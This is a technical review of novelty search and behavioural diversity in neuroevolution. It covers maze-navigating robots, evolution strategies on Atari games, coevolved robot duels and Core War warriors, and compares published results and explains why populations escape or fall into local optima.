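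The archive records places the population has left, so that robots get low novelty scores for going back to them. A robot enters the archive if its novelty is above a threshold. The program lowers the threshold by 5 per cent if 2,500 evaluations pass without a new entry, and raises it by 20 per cent if there are more than four entries in that time. The 2011 paper squares the distances between end positions, which would change the numbers in the example but not the order.

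Novelty search uses the goal only to decide when to stop. The program checks each robot and ends the run when one has solved the maze.

### The same NEAT in both versions

Both versions used rtNEAT, the form of NEAT that was developed for *NERO* and replaces one network at a time. Each had a population of 250, a limit of 250,000 evaluations per run, and the same settings for mutation and species. They differed only in the score used for selection. A third version gave every robot a random fitness, to check that novelty search was more than a random search.

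The 2011 paper lists a coefficient of 3 for weight differences, compared with 0.4 in most of the original NEAT experiments. Networks with the same structure could therefore fall into different species more easily, although this also depended on the distance threshold, which varied during the run.

Lehman and Stanley ran each version 40 times on each maze.

| What selection favoured | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average evaluations | Hard maze: runs solved | Hard maze: average evaluations |
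|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 56,334 | 3 | not given |
| New end positions | 40 | 18,274 | 39 | 35,109 |
| Nothing (random) | 21 | not given | 4 | not given |

The average for the hard maze covers only the 39 successful runs. Elsewhere, the 2011 paper reports four successes for the fitness-based version on the hard maze instead of three, but this hardly affects the comparison.

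In the medium maze, selecting for closeness succeeded every time, while random selection succeeded about half the time. Novelty search was the fastest method in this maze, although its runs varied so much that the standard deviation (20,447) was larger than the average. It also found smaller networks, with about 25 connections on average instead of 67. In the hard maze, selecting for closeness did no better than random selection.

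### Why the species did not help

NEAT's quota rule should have kept species in the dead ends from crowding out the others. In the invented example, a species in the side corridor would have a mean fitness of about 183, compared with 280 for a species in the dead end. The side-corridor species would therefore be at a mild disadvantage, with about 65 per cent as many offspring.

The problem more likely arose within each species. Suppose some members of a species finish in the side corridor and others in the dead end. Fitness sharing doesn't change the ranking within a species, so the robots in the dead end, which rank higher, still leave more descendants. Several species can reach the same dead end without being penalised by NEAT, because their genomes differ, whereas novelty search penalises them because it compares where robots finish.

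The end positions that Lehman and Stanley plotted from typical runs fit this explanation. Robots clustered around the local optima when selection favoured closeness to the goal, but spread much more evenly through the maze when it favoured novelty. The plots don't identify species, however, so they can't confirm that several species shared a dead end.

Lehman and Stanley conclude that pursuing the objective causes the failure, and that diversity maintenance alone cannot fix it, since NEAT already used fitness sharing and still failed. Their results show that NEAT's species were not enough in this maze, but not whether the species helped, because Lehman and Stanley did not run a version without them. Without species, the fitness-based search might have failed in all 40 runs, or done just as well.

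Jean-Baptiste Mouret's 2009 replication of the maze results fills part of this gap. According to Lehman and Stanley, he used a different evolutionary algorithm that did not maintain genetic diversity and started with random network structures. Selecting for novelty alone still found solutions fastest, while combining novelty with fitness found more exact ones. Novelty search therefore doesn't seem to need NEAT's species to escape these dead ends.

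### Choosing what counts as behaviour

Novelty search still requires designers to choose how to describe behaviour. An end position suits the maze because solving it means finishing in a particular place. Lehman and Stanley tested several alternatives on the hard maze, with 40 runs for each.

When they recorded the robot's position 200 times per trial, so that each behaviour consisted of 400 numbers instead of two, novelty search solved the maze about as quickly as before, despite the vast number of possible behaviours. They suggest that NEAT helped because it starts with small networks, which tend to produce simple behaviours before chaotic ones.

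A coarser description, which divided the maze into a grid and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical, also worked surprisingly well. Only the two coarsest grids slowed the search noticeably. The slowest, a 4 by 4 grid, needed 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times as many as with exact positions.

Using fitness as the description of behaviour worked much less well and solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. A robot then counts as novel only if its distance from the goal is new, so all positions at the same distance are treated as identical. Once many robots have finished in a dead end 20 units from the goal, a robot at that distance on the correct route does not count as novel. This still worked better than selecting for closeness to the goal. Variety therefore helped most when the description of behaviour distinguished dead ends from steps along the correct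 route.

### Removing the outer walls

Novelty search did poorly when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's walls, so that robots could drive out into unlimited empty space. It solved this version in only 5 of 100 runs. Selecting for closeness solved it in 2 of 100, which is not a significant difference.

In the closed maze, a robot that keeps hitting the same wall soon stops being novel, so the search has to produce robots that can steer around walls to reach new places. Outside the maze, a robot can reach a new place just by driving off at a slightly different angle, which is much easier to evolve and can earn as much novelty or more. Leaving the maze is rather like an exploit of the novelty measure, because these robots score highly in a way the designers didn't want.

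Gomes (2013) describes novelty search as unaffected by premature convergence because it has no fixed objective. That may be true, but the open maze shows that a population can keep spreading out without getting any closer to a solution.

Combining the two kinds of selection may help. *Evolutionary Algorithms using Combined Objective and Novelty*, a student course paper, reports that a blend of novelty and closeness was more efficient than either alone in mazes without outer walls. This is weak evidence, but the idea is plausible, since rewarding closeness should keep robots near the maze while rewarding novelty should help them leave its dead ends.

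### Other tasks

Novelty search also has an advantage outside mazes. Lehman and Stanley again used NEAT, with the same settings in both versions, to evolve a simulated robot to walk on two legs. Fitness was the squared distance the robot covered in 15 seconds, and behaviour was recorded as its position at each second.

At first, every robot falls over. Selecting for distance favours those that fall furthest, but falling further doesn't lead to walking. A long fall is unwanted behaviour, like the toppling of the creatures Karl Sims evolved. But here good walking scores higher than falling, so a better search should help.

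In 50 runs of each version, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for fitness-based search. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best from fitness-based search walked 6.8 metres. More than 40 per cent of the fitness-based runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps, while 80 per cent of the novelty runs found a regular stepping rhythm.

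In a follow-up chapter, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley report that novelty search also did better on a wide variety of randomly generated problems. They argue that the more ambitious a goal is, the less useful the score is as a guide to reaching it.

Games can have this problem from the first generation. Lehman and Stanley give the example of evolving a checkers player against a world-class opponent. All the early players lose, so selection on wins can't distinguish between them. Novelty search could reward players for losing in new ways until one eventually won. Lehman and Stanley did not test this, but Gomes credits Mouret and Doncieux with showing in 2009 that novelty can help evolution get started. Other researchers later added novelty to evolution strategies to help them escape poor strategies. But novelty search could also reward unintended ways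 of ending a game, such as crashing the opponent's program with a distant stone in the five-in-a-row contest.

### Different genomes, same behaviour

Two networks can behave identically even if their structures differ. Suppose a robot's network always drives forward at full speed. Mutation adds a neuron and another connection, which push the same output harder. The output is already at its maximum, so the robot moves as before. But if the network is small, its three extra genes can put it in a new species. Walls can have a similar effect by stopping two robots in the same corner even if the robots steer differently.

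*Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics* (Mouret and Doncieux, 2012) reviewed and tested methods that reward diverse behaviour instead of diverse genomes. These methods don't require measuring the distance between two network structures, and they don't count different encodings of the same behaviour as variety. Encouraging behavioural diversity substantially improved the search on all three robot tasks and with both kinds of genome tested.

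Some of the distance measures were specific to a task, like the end position in a maze. Another, the Hamming distance, works on any task. The program converts each robot's sensor and motor readings over time into a string of zeros and ones, then counts the places where two robots' strings differ, so 10110 and 10011 have a distance of 2. The Hamming distance did at least as well as the task-specific measures, so experimenters may not need to know in advance which part of a robot's behaviour matters.

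The most effective methods treated fitness and diversity as separate objectives. Such a method prefers a candidate unless another is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. In the earlier table, the robot in the dead end has the highest fitness, the robot in the side corridor has the highest novelty, and the robot near the start is in between on both. No robot beats another on both objectives, so the method would treat all three as worth keeping.

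Experimenters can also use several measures of behaviour in a single run. In *Behavioral Diversity with Multiple Behavioral Distances*, Doncieux and Mouret (2013) found that this improved performance and removed the need to pick the best measure beforehand. Switching between the measures worked better than averaging them and took less computation.

### If a bug opened the walls

In all these experiments, success meant completing the task. In the maze, the goal has the highest fitness, so a search that escapes dead ends can only improve the result. Neither paper reports a bug that the robot could exploit.

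However, the robots are similar to those in *NERO*, which learned to wiggle their way up walls. If a bug in the maze simulator let a wiggling robot pass through walls, a dead end close to the goal would be a good starting point, because a robot pushing against its end wall might need only a small mutation to get through. Selecting for closeness to the goal could then solve the hard maze in most runs, even though no robot had learned the route.

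Novelty search might find the bug too, since passing through walls lets the robot reach new places. That would help someone looking for bugs, and researchers have since used varied populations to test games for this reason. But novelty search would not prevent the exploit, because the program checks only the end position and would stop as soon as a wiggling robot finished near the goal.

If the run continued, the wiggle would not take over as a high-scoring exploit can, because a behaviour loses its novelty as it becomes common. But novelty search would treat a robot that drove around the walls the same as one that went through them if both finished in the same place, so driving around would not count as novel once another robot had reached that place by going through. Recording the robot's position 200 times per trial would distinguish the two routes, so the search could reward both. The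 experimenter would still have to examine the routes and reject the one that went through the wall.

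## Seaquest: populations rewarded for novelty

In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the player steers a submarine, rescues divers and shoots sharks and enemy submarines. When Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained networks to play it with evolution strategies, most runs converged on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. After the full training time, five of the six runs averaged between 947 and 1,424 points.

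This strategy is a local optimum and doesn't exploit a bug. Better play scores far more, but the first steps towards it lower the score. According to *Design of Artificial Intelligence Agents for Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), surfacing refills the submarine's oxygen, but the player loses a life if no diver is on board.

Suppose a submarine has three lives and oxygen for 60 seconds, and earns 4 points per second while it shoots. If it never surfaces, it earns 720 points. If it surfaces without a diver after 40 seconds each time, it loses its lives sooner and earns only 480. If it instead shoots for 40 seconds and spends 20 seconds fetching a diver and surfacing, it earns 160 points per trip and keeps its lives, so it passes 720 on the fifth trip. A network that has learned to surface but not to fetch divers therefore scores lower than one that never surfaces, even though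 it has learned part of the better strategy.

### Several networks and a shared archive

*Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conti, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) combined evolution strategies with novelty search to escape such traps. Their group at Uber AI Labs included Lehman and Stanley.

Their program keeps a few networks, each the centre of its own evolution strategy: five in walking tasks and three in Atari games. In each generation it picks one network to update, with a probability proportional to that network's novelty, and makes thousands of randomly changed copies. Each copy plays and receives a reward f and a novelty N, which is its average distance from the ten most similar behaviours in an archive. The program then changes the chosen network's weights θ to

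θ + (α/nσ) · (s1·ε1 + s2·ε2 + … + sn·εn)

where n is the number of copies, εi the random numbers for copy i, σ the size of the random changes and α the step size. The methods differ only in the score si they give each copy, apart from the plain strategy's use of a single network.

| Method | Score si of copy i |
|---|---|
| Plain evolution strategy | fi |
| NS-ES (novelty alone) | Ni |
| NSR-ES (novelty and reward equally) | (fi + Ni)/2 |
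| NSRA-ES (adaptive weight w) | w·fi + (1 − w)·Ni |

Rewards and novelty have different scales, so the program converts each to ranks before combining them. After the update, it adds the chosen network's behaviour to the archive, which all the networks share. A network therefore counts as more novel when it behaves differently from its own ancestors and the other networks. Unlike species in NEAT, the networks cannot displace one another, although a more novel network gets more updates.

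### Adapting the weight

In NSRA-ES, the weight on reward, w, starts at 1, so the search follows reward alone. If 50 generations pass without a new best score, w falls by 0.05. Each new best score raises it by 0.05, up to a maximum of 1. The published pseudocode applies w to novelty instead, but the experiments optimized the networks for reward first, as the paper's text describes.

For example, two copies of a *Seaquest* network might be ranked for reward and novelty on a scale from 0 to 1. One keeps its submarine at the bottom and ranks 0.9 for reward and 0.1 for novelty. The other surfaces its submarine too early and ranks 0.2 for reward and 0.9 for novelty. Suppose the best score stops improving at generation 20.

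| w | Generation, if w can fall every 50 generations | Generation, if w can fall every 10 | Copy that stays down | Copy that surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 20 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 170 | 50 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 520 | 120 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The copy that surfaces gets the higher score only when w has fallen to 0.50. Conti and colleagues trained on *Seaquest* for 200 generations, so with the slower schedule the run would end long before w fell that far.

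### Walking around a trap

Conti and colleagues first tested the methods on a simulated humanoid with 17 motor commands, controlled by a network with about 167,000 weights. In the ordinary task, the reward depended mainly on how far the humanoid walked, in any direction. In the second task, they put a small three-sided enclosure in front of the start and rewarded only forward distance. A humanoid that walked straight ahead ended up inside the enclosure, and had to give up some reward to go around it.

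They ran each method ten times on each task. The table gives the median reward of the best network from each run.

| Task | Plain strategy | NS-ES | NSR-ES | NSRA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trap | 8,098.5 | 6,010.5 | 6,756.9 | 7,923.1 |
| Trap | 5.3 | 16.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |

The plain strategy got stuck in the trap in all ten runs. Under NSRA-ES, the humanoid also walked into the enclosure at first, but the weight on novelty increased until it got out, and the search then shifted back toward reward. The task ran for 800 generations, which allowed up to 15 reductions in w, compared with three in *Seaquest*.

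Without the trap, NS-ES and NSR-ES both did significantly worse than the plain evolution strategy, while NSRA-ES did about as well. Like the other two, NSRA-ES divided its updates among five networks, so their worse results probably came from the pressure for novelty and not from keeping several networks.

Having several networks seemed to help with the trap. Some got stuck in the enclosure, which made its interior familiar, so the others scored higher on novelty for exploring around it. But Conti and colleagues didn't test a single network rewarded for novelty, or several networks without that reward, so they could not measure how much each factor contributed.

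### Twelve Atari games

Conti and colleagues tested each method on twelve Atari games, with five runs per game. They chose five of the games because the plain strategy had stalled on them in preliminary tests. The table gives median scores for the five games with suspected traps, followed by four of the others.

| Game | Plain strategy | NS-ES | NSR-ES | NSRA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seaquest* | 960 | 1,044.5 | 2,329.7 | 960 |
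| *Frostbite* | 367.4 | 250 | 2,978.6 | 3,785.4 |
| *Q\*bert* | 1,075 | 1,234.1 | 1,400 | 1,350 |
| *Freeway* | 31.1 | 22.8 | 32.3 | 32.9 |
| *Beam Rider* | 871.7 | 805.5 | 876.9 | 906.4 |
| *Alien* | 3,283.8 | 1,124.5 | 2,186.2 | 4,846.4 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,129.4 | 527.5 | 732.9 | 1,140.9 |
| *Zaxxon* | 9,885 | 1,761.9 | 6,723.3 | 7,303.3 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In *Seaquest*, the plain strategy again stayed underwater. NS-ES learned to come up for air in all five runs, but its median score rose by less than 10 per cent because nothing rewarded it for shooting well. *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* (Segal and Sipper, 2022) describes this weakness as a general one, in which novelty search can come close to an optimum and then explore elsewhere instead of improving. NSR-ES both surfaced and shot well, and more than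 doubled the plain strategy's score.

NSRA-ES failed in *Seaquest* because w fell too slowly. When Conti and colleagues let w change every 10 generations instead of every 50, NSRA-ES did about as well as NSR-ES. They found this setting after seeing the failure, so the result isn't independent evidence that the adaptive method works without tuning.

NSR-ES beat the plain strategy in all five games with suspected traps, though by only about 5 points in *Beam Rider*. Both scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and NSR-ES did worse in the other six games. Novelty alone beat the plain strategy in only two of the twelve games, *Seaquest* and *Q\*bert*, and did worse in nine. In *Zaxxon*, it scored over 80 per cent lower than the plain strategy. NSRA-ES did better than the plain strategy in eight games and worse in two.

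### How the program describes behaviour

Conti and colleagues recorded only the humanoid's final position. This worked in the task with the trap because a humanoid that steps around the enclosure finishes somewhere new. But the ordinary task also rewarded saving energy and avoiding hard impacts, which the final position doesn't reflect. That may partly explain why NS-ES scored lower on the ordinary task.

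To compare how programs behaved in *Seaquest*, Conti and colleagues recorded the console's memory at every step. Its 128 numbers describe the whole state of the game, including the positions of the player and enemies. The network itself still saw only the screen. Recording only the submarine's final position might not distinguish one that stays at the bottom until it dies from one that surfaces twice before dying at the bottom.

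To compare two games, the program measures how far apart their memory states are at each step and adds up the distances. If one game ends earlier, the program repeats that game's last state until the lengths match. Longer games therefore tend to count as more novel. For example, if a game's state differs from an earlier game's by 50 units at every step, the distance is 50,000 after 1,000 steps and 100,000 after 2,000, even though the later steps are no more unusual than the earlier ones.

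In *Seaquest*, this bias probably helped, because a submarine that surfaces successfully lasts longer. Conti and colleagues kept it because it improved their results overall, although they note that playing for longer is not better in every Atari game. The bias could also favour an exploit such as the endless loop in *Krull*, where a player would earn novelty for surviving as well as points for each lap, at least until the archive contained many similar games.

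Other researchers have described a player's behaviour by its actions. Jackson and Daley (2019), in *Novelty Search for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Network Weights*, compared whole sequences of actions in four Atari games by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into another. They found that this provided effective selection pressure. *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports runs of NSR-ES with a shorter description, the actions a network chooses in 20 situations sampled from recent play. In *Seaquest*, if none of the 20 situations showed the oxygen running low, a network that had just learned to surface in time might look the same as one that had not.

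### Restarts and tuning as alternatives

One NeurIPS reviewer of *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) asked whether restarting the plain evolution strategy, or making larger random changes, would work as well. Another thought the humanoid's trap looked designed for the method, since the behaviour measure rewarded exactly the movement that the trap required.

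Restarts don't look promising for the humanoid, because all ten runs of the plain strategy got stuck. That result is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 26 per cent.

The objection is stronger for the Atari games. One of the three *Seaquest* runs that Chrabaszcz and colleagues made with their canonical strategy averaged 2,850 points without any reward for novelty, more than NSR-ES's median. On *Q\*bert*, their three canonical runs averaged at least 5,850 points after the shorter training time, while the best median in Conti and colleagues' experiments was 1,400. The two groups used different networks and settings, so the scores aren't a fair comparison of the algorithms. But they show that a search can stall because of its settings, and that changing them may help more than adding novelty. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's earlier experiments had not fallen into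 this *Seaquest* trap with other settings, but argue that a plain strategy can still get stuck when it does meet a major trap.

### Later tests

Equal weighting can fail when reward and novelty conflict. Colas, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) warned in *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution* that mixing them may then be inefficient. *Assessing Quality-Diversity Neuro-Evolution Algorithms Performance in Hard Exploration Problems* (2022) reports that NSRA-ES scored much better than NSR-ES (−2 against −26) in a maze for a simulated four-legged robot. A likely reason is that NSR-ES always gave reward half the weight, which kept steering the robot into dead ends, while NSRA-ES could reduce that weight until the robot got out.

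In *Utilizing Novelty-based Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning*, Lorenc (2025) repeated the ordinary humanoid task with his own implementation and ten runs per setting. He also trained Decision Transformers, which choose actions from a record of recent play and had about five times as many weights as the original network. With these models, NSR-ES reached distances comparable to the plain strategy's but needed about three times the computation. NS-ES made some progress but would have needed far more computation. Lorenc didn't include a trap, so his results confirm that rewarding novelty takes more computation but don't test its main benefit.

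Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) did test whether a stuck population could escape, in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates its best networks. In DeepSea, a task in which only one path earns the reward, they repeatedly changed which actions followed that path, so a population adapted to the old actions could get stuck. With a reward for novelty, the algorithm found the path again after 57 per cent of the changes, compared with 11 per cent without it. Their program also learned a description of behaviour from what the networks observed, so nobody had to choose one by hand.

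The benefit appeared only in the best individual network. A network made by averaging the whole population's weights did not improve, because the members solved different tasks and the averaged network could not solve any of them.

### When variety repairs a bad strategy

As in the maze, a varied population can replace a bad strategy only if a better one scores higher and the measure of behaviour registers the steps towards it. *Seaquest* met both conditions, because surfacing leads to higher scores in the long run and even a failed attempt to surface changes the console's memory. Higher scores were also possible in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but recording the memory did not lead any of the methods to score a single point.

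The adaptive rule reinforces an exploit if it scores higher than good play. Suppose NSRA-ES is stuck on an ordinary strategy in *Q\*bert*, and the growing weight on novelty leads one network to the blinking platforms. Its score would be a new record, so w would rise and the search would put more effort into repeating the exploit. Conti and colleagues' program also saves the network with the highest average reward and returns it at the end, so it would return the one that used the bug. It does this even in NS-ES, which otherwise ignores reward.

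## Robot duels: diversity among opponents

In the maze and in *Seaquest*, a player's score depended only on its own actions and the game. In a duel, the score also depends on the opponent, so a player can score highly by exploiting one opponent's habits and still play badly against everyone else. If its opponents differ, a trick that beats only one of them adds little to its score.

Many experimenters get their opponents through coevolution, in which fitness depends on opponents or partners that are also evolving. Nolfi and Pagliuca (*Frontiers in Robotics and AI*, 2024) point out that changing opponents automatically provide a wide range of training situations. *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* adds that the experimenter doesn't need to start with an expert program, and that the players can't overfit to a fixed expert. Coevolving players can still overfit to one another.

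### Three ways to stop improving

In a simple example, one population consists of penalty kickers, who shoot left or right, and the other of goalkeepers, who save a shot by diving to the same side.

If most kickers shoot left, selection favours keepers that dive left. It then favours kickers that shoot right, then keepers that dive right, and so on, in a pattern called cycling. Each generation's champion beats its current opponents, but a keeper from generation 500 may be no better than one from generation 1.

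The two populations can also reach a stalemate in which half the players use each side and keepers save half the shots. A keeper that watched the kicker's feet might eventually save 70 per cent, but the first keepers to try this dive late and save only 30 per cent, so selection removes them. While the keepers only guess, selection doesn't favour kickers that disguise their shots. Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Caring versus Sharing* (2003), call this a mediocre stable state. It resembles collusion, although the players have made no agreement, and the scoring rule can encourage it. If a win earned 3 points and a draw 2, players who always drew with each other would outscore any attacker who won less than two thirds of its games and lost the rest.

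The third failure is disengagement. If the keepers save every shot, all kickers score zero and all keepers get the maximum score. Because scores don't differ within either population, selection has no effect, and random mutations gradually destroy the skills of both populations.

Cartlidge and Bullock produced disengagement in a contest between strings of 100 digits, in which the string with more ones wins. They used two populations of 25 strings. The first had an advantage because 75 per cent of its mutations produced a one, compared with 50 per cent in the second. In a typical run, the populations disengaged at about generation 250, drifted back to about 75 and 50 ones respectively, and did not recover until about generation 500.

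Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy was to stop rewarding the stronger population for winning as often as possible. A string's fitness became

f = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

where x is its number of wins as a fraction of the best string's, and λ is the fraction that earns the most. If λ is 0.75, a string with three quarters of the best string's wins gets a fitness of 1, while the best string gets 0.89. When Cartlidge and Bullock repeated the run and introduced this rule at generation 250, the populations stayed engaged. If λ is too low, though, both populations tend to stagnate below their best.

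### Rules of the robot duel

Stanley and Miikkulainen designed their robot duel so that many different strategies could succeed. Two simulated robots start on opposite sides of a room, facing away from each other, with nine pieces of food between them. Eating raises a robot's energy, while moving and turning use it up. When the robots collide, the one with more energy wins.

Each robot's network receives information about nearby food, the other robot, the walls and the difference in energy between the two, so a robot can detect whether it would win a collision. To do well, it has to collect food, chase a weaker opponent, avoid a stronger one, and switch between these behaviors at the right time.

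If the robots have not collided after 750 time steps, neither scores. A draw is therefore worth no more than a loss, and the two populations can't earn points by avoiding each other.

### Opponents from different species

Two populations of 256 networks evolved at the same time under NEAT, each with a target of ten species. Every network played 12 opponents. Four were the champions of the other population's four best species. The program chose the other eight at random from a hall of fame of champions from all earlier generations. Each pair of robots dueled twice, switching sides of the room, and a network earned one point per win, up to 24.

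Speciation protects new structures and also supplies varied opponents in the robot duels. Suppose a robot has a trick that works against only one strategy. If all four current opponents used that strategy, the trick would earn 8 points. If only one did, it would earn 2, while a robot that could beat three of the four would earn 6.

The hall of fame discourages cycling because it accounts for 16 of the 24 games, so a robot that can no longer beat older strategies loses many points. In the penalty example, a keeper that only dived left would regularly meet kickers from the generations that shot right.

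Stanley and Miikkulainen say the four species champions are guaranteed to be diverse because the distance between them must exceed the compatibility threshold. That distance compares their genomes rather than their play, so all four could share a weakness. This was somewhat less likely than in the original NEAT experiments because weight differences counted five times as much, so two networks with the same structure could more easily end up in different species.

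### Measuring progress without a fixed score

A network's score in training doesn't show whether it is better than its ancestors, because its opponents change too. A network that wins 12 games in generation 400 may be far more skilled than one that wins 20 in generation 10.

Stanley and Miikkulainen used a method they called a dominance tournament. In each generation, the best networks from the two populations played each other 288 times, twice on each of 144 food layouts, swapping sides between the two games. These layouts added two pieces of food to the nine used in training, which made it harder to win with a memorised route. The first generation's winner started a list of dominant strategies. Each later winner played 288 games against every strategy on the list and joined it only if it beat them all.

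Suppose the list contains A and B, and a new champion C beats B but loses to A. Because C lost to A, it doesn't join, so the list can never contain a cycle. But C may still be able to beat a strategy that joins later. The last strategy on the list has therefore beaten all the others on it, but not necessarily every champion of the run.

### Growing networks against fixed ones

The experiment had 33 runs of 500 generations each. In 13 of them, NEAT started without hidden neurons and let the networks grow. In the others, the networks kept a fixed structure or started large and lost connections.

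To compare the versions, Stanley and Miikkulainen took the last dominant strategy from each run and matched it against the lists from the growing runs. A strategy that beat opponents up to the 13th on a list of 15 scored 13/15, or 87 per cent.

| Networks | Runs | Dominant strategies per run | Average score | Generation in which growing networks reached the same level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 13 | 15.2 | 91.4% | 343 |
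| Fixed, 5 hidden neurons | 7 | 13.0 | 80.3% | 159 |
| Fixed, 10 hidden neurons | 3 | 12.0 | 40.4% | 24 |
| Fixed, structure of the best grown network | 5 | 14.0 | 82.4% | 193 |
| Shrinking from 12 hidden neurons | 5 | 23.2 | 57.3% | 56 |

Growing networks did significantly better than every alternative. Even networks that started with the structure of the best grown network did worse, which suggests that building a structure gradually while tuning its weights helps. The shrinking networks produced the longest lists of dominant strategies but much weaker players, because each new dominant strategy was only a small improvement. The number of dominant strategies therefore can't be used to compare methods.

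All the lists used for scoring came from growing runs, which might favour players that evolved against similar opponents. This possible bias does not easily explain a gap as large as the one for fixed networks with 10 hidden neurons, none of which beat the last dominant strategy of any growing run. It is a more serious concern for the scores just above 80 per cent.

The paper does not test the effect of varied opponents separately. The fixed networks also had species, based on differences in their weights, and met opponents chosen in the same way. The paper reports no runs without species and none without a hall of fame. This mixture of opponents plausibly made tricks against a single rival less useful, but the comparison between fixed and growing networks is evidence only about the effect of growth.

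### How one species improved

Stanley and Miikkulainen followed the species that produced the 17th and last dominant strategy in one of the growing runs.

The best network in generation 100 had no hidden neurons. The robot mostly followed its opponent, and won if they happened to collide while it had more energy. But it followed opponents even when they had more energy, and it missed chances to eat.

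By generation 200, changes in the weights had produced a resting strategy. When the robot was well behind on energy, it stopped moving while its opponent used up energy driving around. The opponent was often weak enough to attack by the time it came close.

In generation 267, the species had a hidden neuron that let the robot switch abruptly to an all-out attack. The robot no longer had to stay close to its opponent, so it could collect more food, and it could still rest. By generation 315, a second hidden neuron had improved the timing of the attack. The robot now watched from a distance while it ate or rested, and moved in only when a win was certain.

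The first of these neurons came from mating with another species, where it had already been improving for several generations. That species preserved a useful neuron until the winning species could acquire it. This is a single example, but it shows a benefit of speciation that comparing growing and fixed networks could not isolate.

Waiting also appeared in other runs. In one game, two pieces of food remained and both robots had about the same energy. One robot ate the piece nearer to it, then set off across the room for the last one. The other sat still, although this left it temporarily behind, and then reached the last piece first because it was closer. The robot that had waited had more energy when they met.

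Waiting takes advantage of an opponent that wastes energy. Stanley and Miikkulainen saw similar waiting against several opponents and in several runs, which suggests that it was useful more generally and not just as a trick against one rival.

### Rewarding unusual wins

The robot duel gave one point for every win. Competitive fitness sharing, which Rosin and Belew describe in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (1997), instead makes a win worth more if few other players can achieve it. The fitness of player i is

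fi = Σ 1/Nj

where the sum runs over every opponent j that player i defeats, and Nj is the number of players who defeat j.

Suppose all 20 players beat a certain weak opponent. A player whose only win is against that opponent has a fitness of 1/20, or 0.05. If another player's only win is against a strong opponent that no one else can beat, its fitness is 1. Even a player that beat ten opponents as weak as the first would score only 0.5. Selection therefore preserves the player with the unusual win, and its descendants can spread the ability through the population.

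Unlike NEAT's fitness sharing, this rule compares results instead of genomes, so it needs no measure of genetic distance. Two very different networks still share the credit for beating the same opponent.

Rosin and Belew combined it with a hall of fame and with shared sampling, a way of choosing opponents from the current population. Shared sampling starts with the player that won the most games, then keeps adding players that did well where those already chosen did badly, until the sample is large enough. According to course slides by Todd Hester, Rosin and Belew tested their methods on Nim and three-dimensional noughts and crosses, and stopped when a player reached perfect play. This standard is stricter than beating the current population, because a perfect player has no weakness for a new opponent to exploit.

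Sharing can also preserve a stalemate. In the penalty example, suppose ten keepers face five kickers who shoot left and five who shoot right. If six keepers dive left and four dive right, each left diver earns 5/6, or 0.83, and each right diver earns 5/4, or 1.25. Selection pushes the keepers back towards an even split. The populations stop alternating between left and right, but keepers that watch the kicker's feet still do badly at first.

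Cartlidge and Bullock studied this problem in a matching game similar to the penalty kicks. Without sharing, the populations cycled. They conclude that sharing encourages groups of specialists and is prone to mediocre stable states, while their own rule, which rewards the stronger side for moderate success, helped populations resist those states.

### Removing each technique in turn

In *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001) measured how much each of Rosin and Belew's techniques contributed. They used SANE, the method behind the five-in-a-row player, to evolve networks for Go on a small board. They evolved one population to play well in general and another to find weaknesses in the first.

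Networks evolved with all three techniques needed 7 generations on average to beat gnugo, a conventional Go program. They needed 12 without the hall of fame, 20 without shared sampling, and 29 without competitive fitness sharing. The networks in this experiment did not train against gnugo, so these numbers measure how quickly their skill carried over to an unfamiliar opponent. They are the most direct evidence here that variety among players and opponents leads to more general play.

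Lubberts and Miikkulainen don't give the number of runs, and gnugo did not seem to be designed for such small boards, so the evidence is limited. But networks that trained directly against gnugo took 18 generations to beat it, compared with 5 in a typical coevolution run, and then stopped improving.

Danny Hillis had a similar experience outside games when he evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. His early attempts got stuck in local optima and overfitted. According to *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015), he first made changes to increase the population's diversity, but got notable results only after he introduced competitive coevolution.

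### Evolving programs for Core War

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, programs called warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction. A warrior wins by making its opponents crash, for instance by overwriting a cell they are about to execute with an instruction that stops them. Some warriors scatter such instructions through the memory. Others copy themselves to many places or search for an enemy before attacking.

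In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve warriors. They gave the model a program's code and asked for a modification that might improve it, instead of changing the program at random.

At each time step, the warriors still running split a fixed amount of fitness equally. In a battle between two warriors, the total is 2. If both last to the end, each gets 1. If one crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 and the survivor gets 1.5, because they split the fitness from the first half and the survivor gets all of it from the second.

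Kumar and colleagues first evolved warriors in separate runs, each against one of 294 fixed opponents written by people. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3 per cent of these opponents. But each one beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent on average, so most had overfitted to the opponent they trained against.

Kumar and colleagues then ran 96 evolutionary sequences in several rounds. In each round, a new warrior fought a hall of fame made up of champions from earlier rounds. When they increased the number of past champions from one to ten, the number of cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A fell by 77 per cent.

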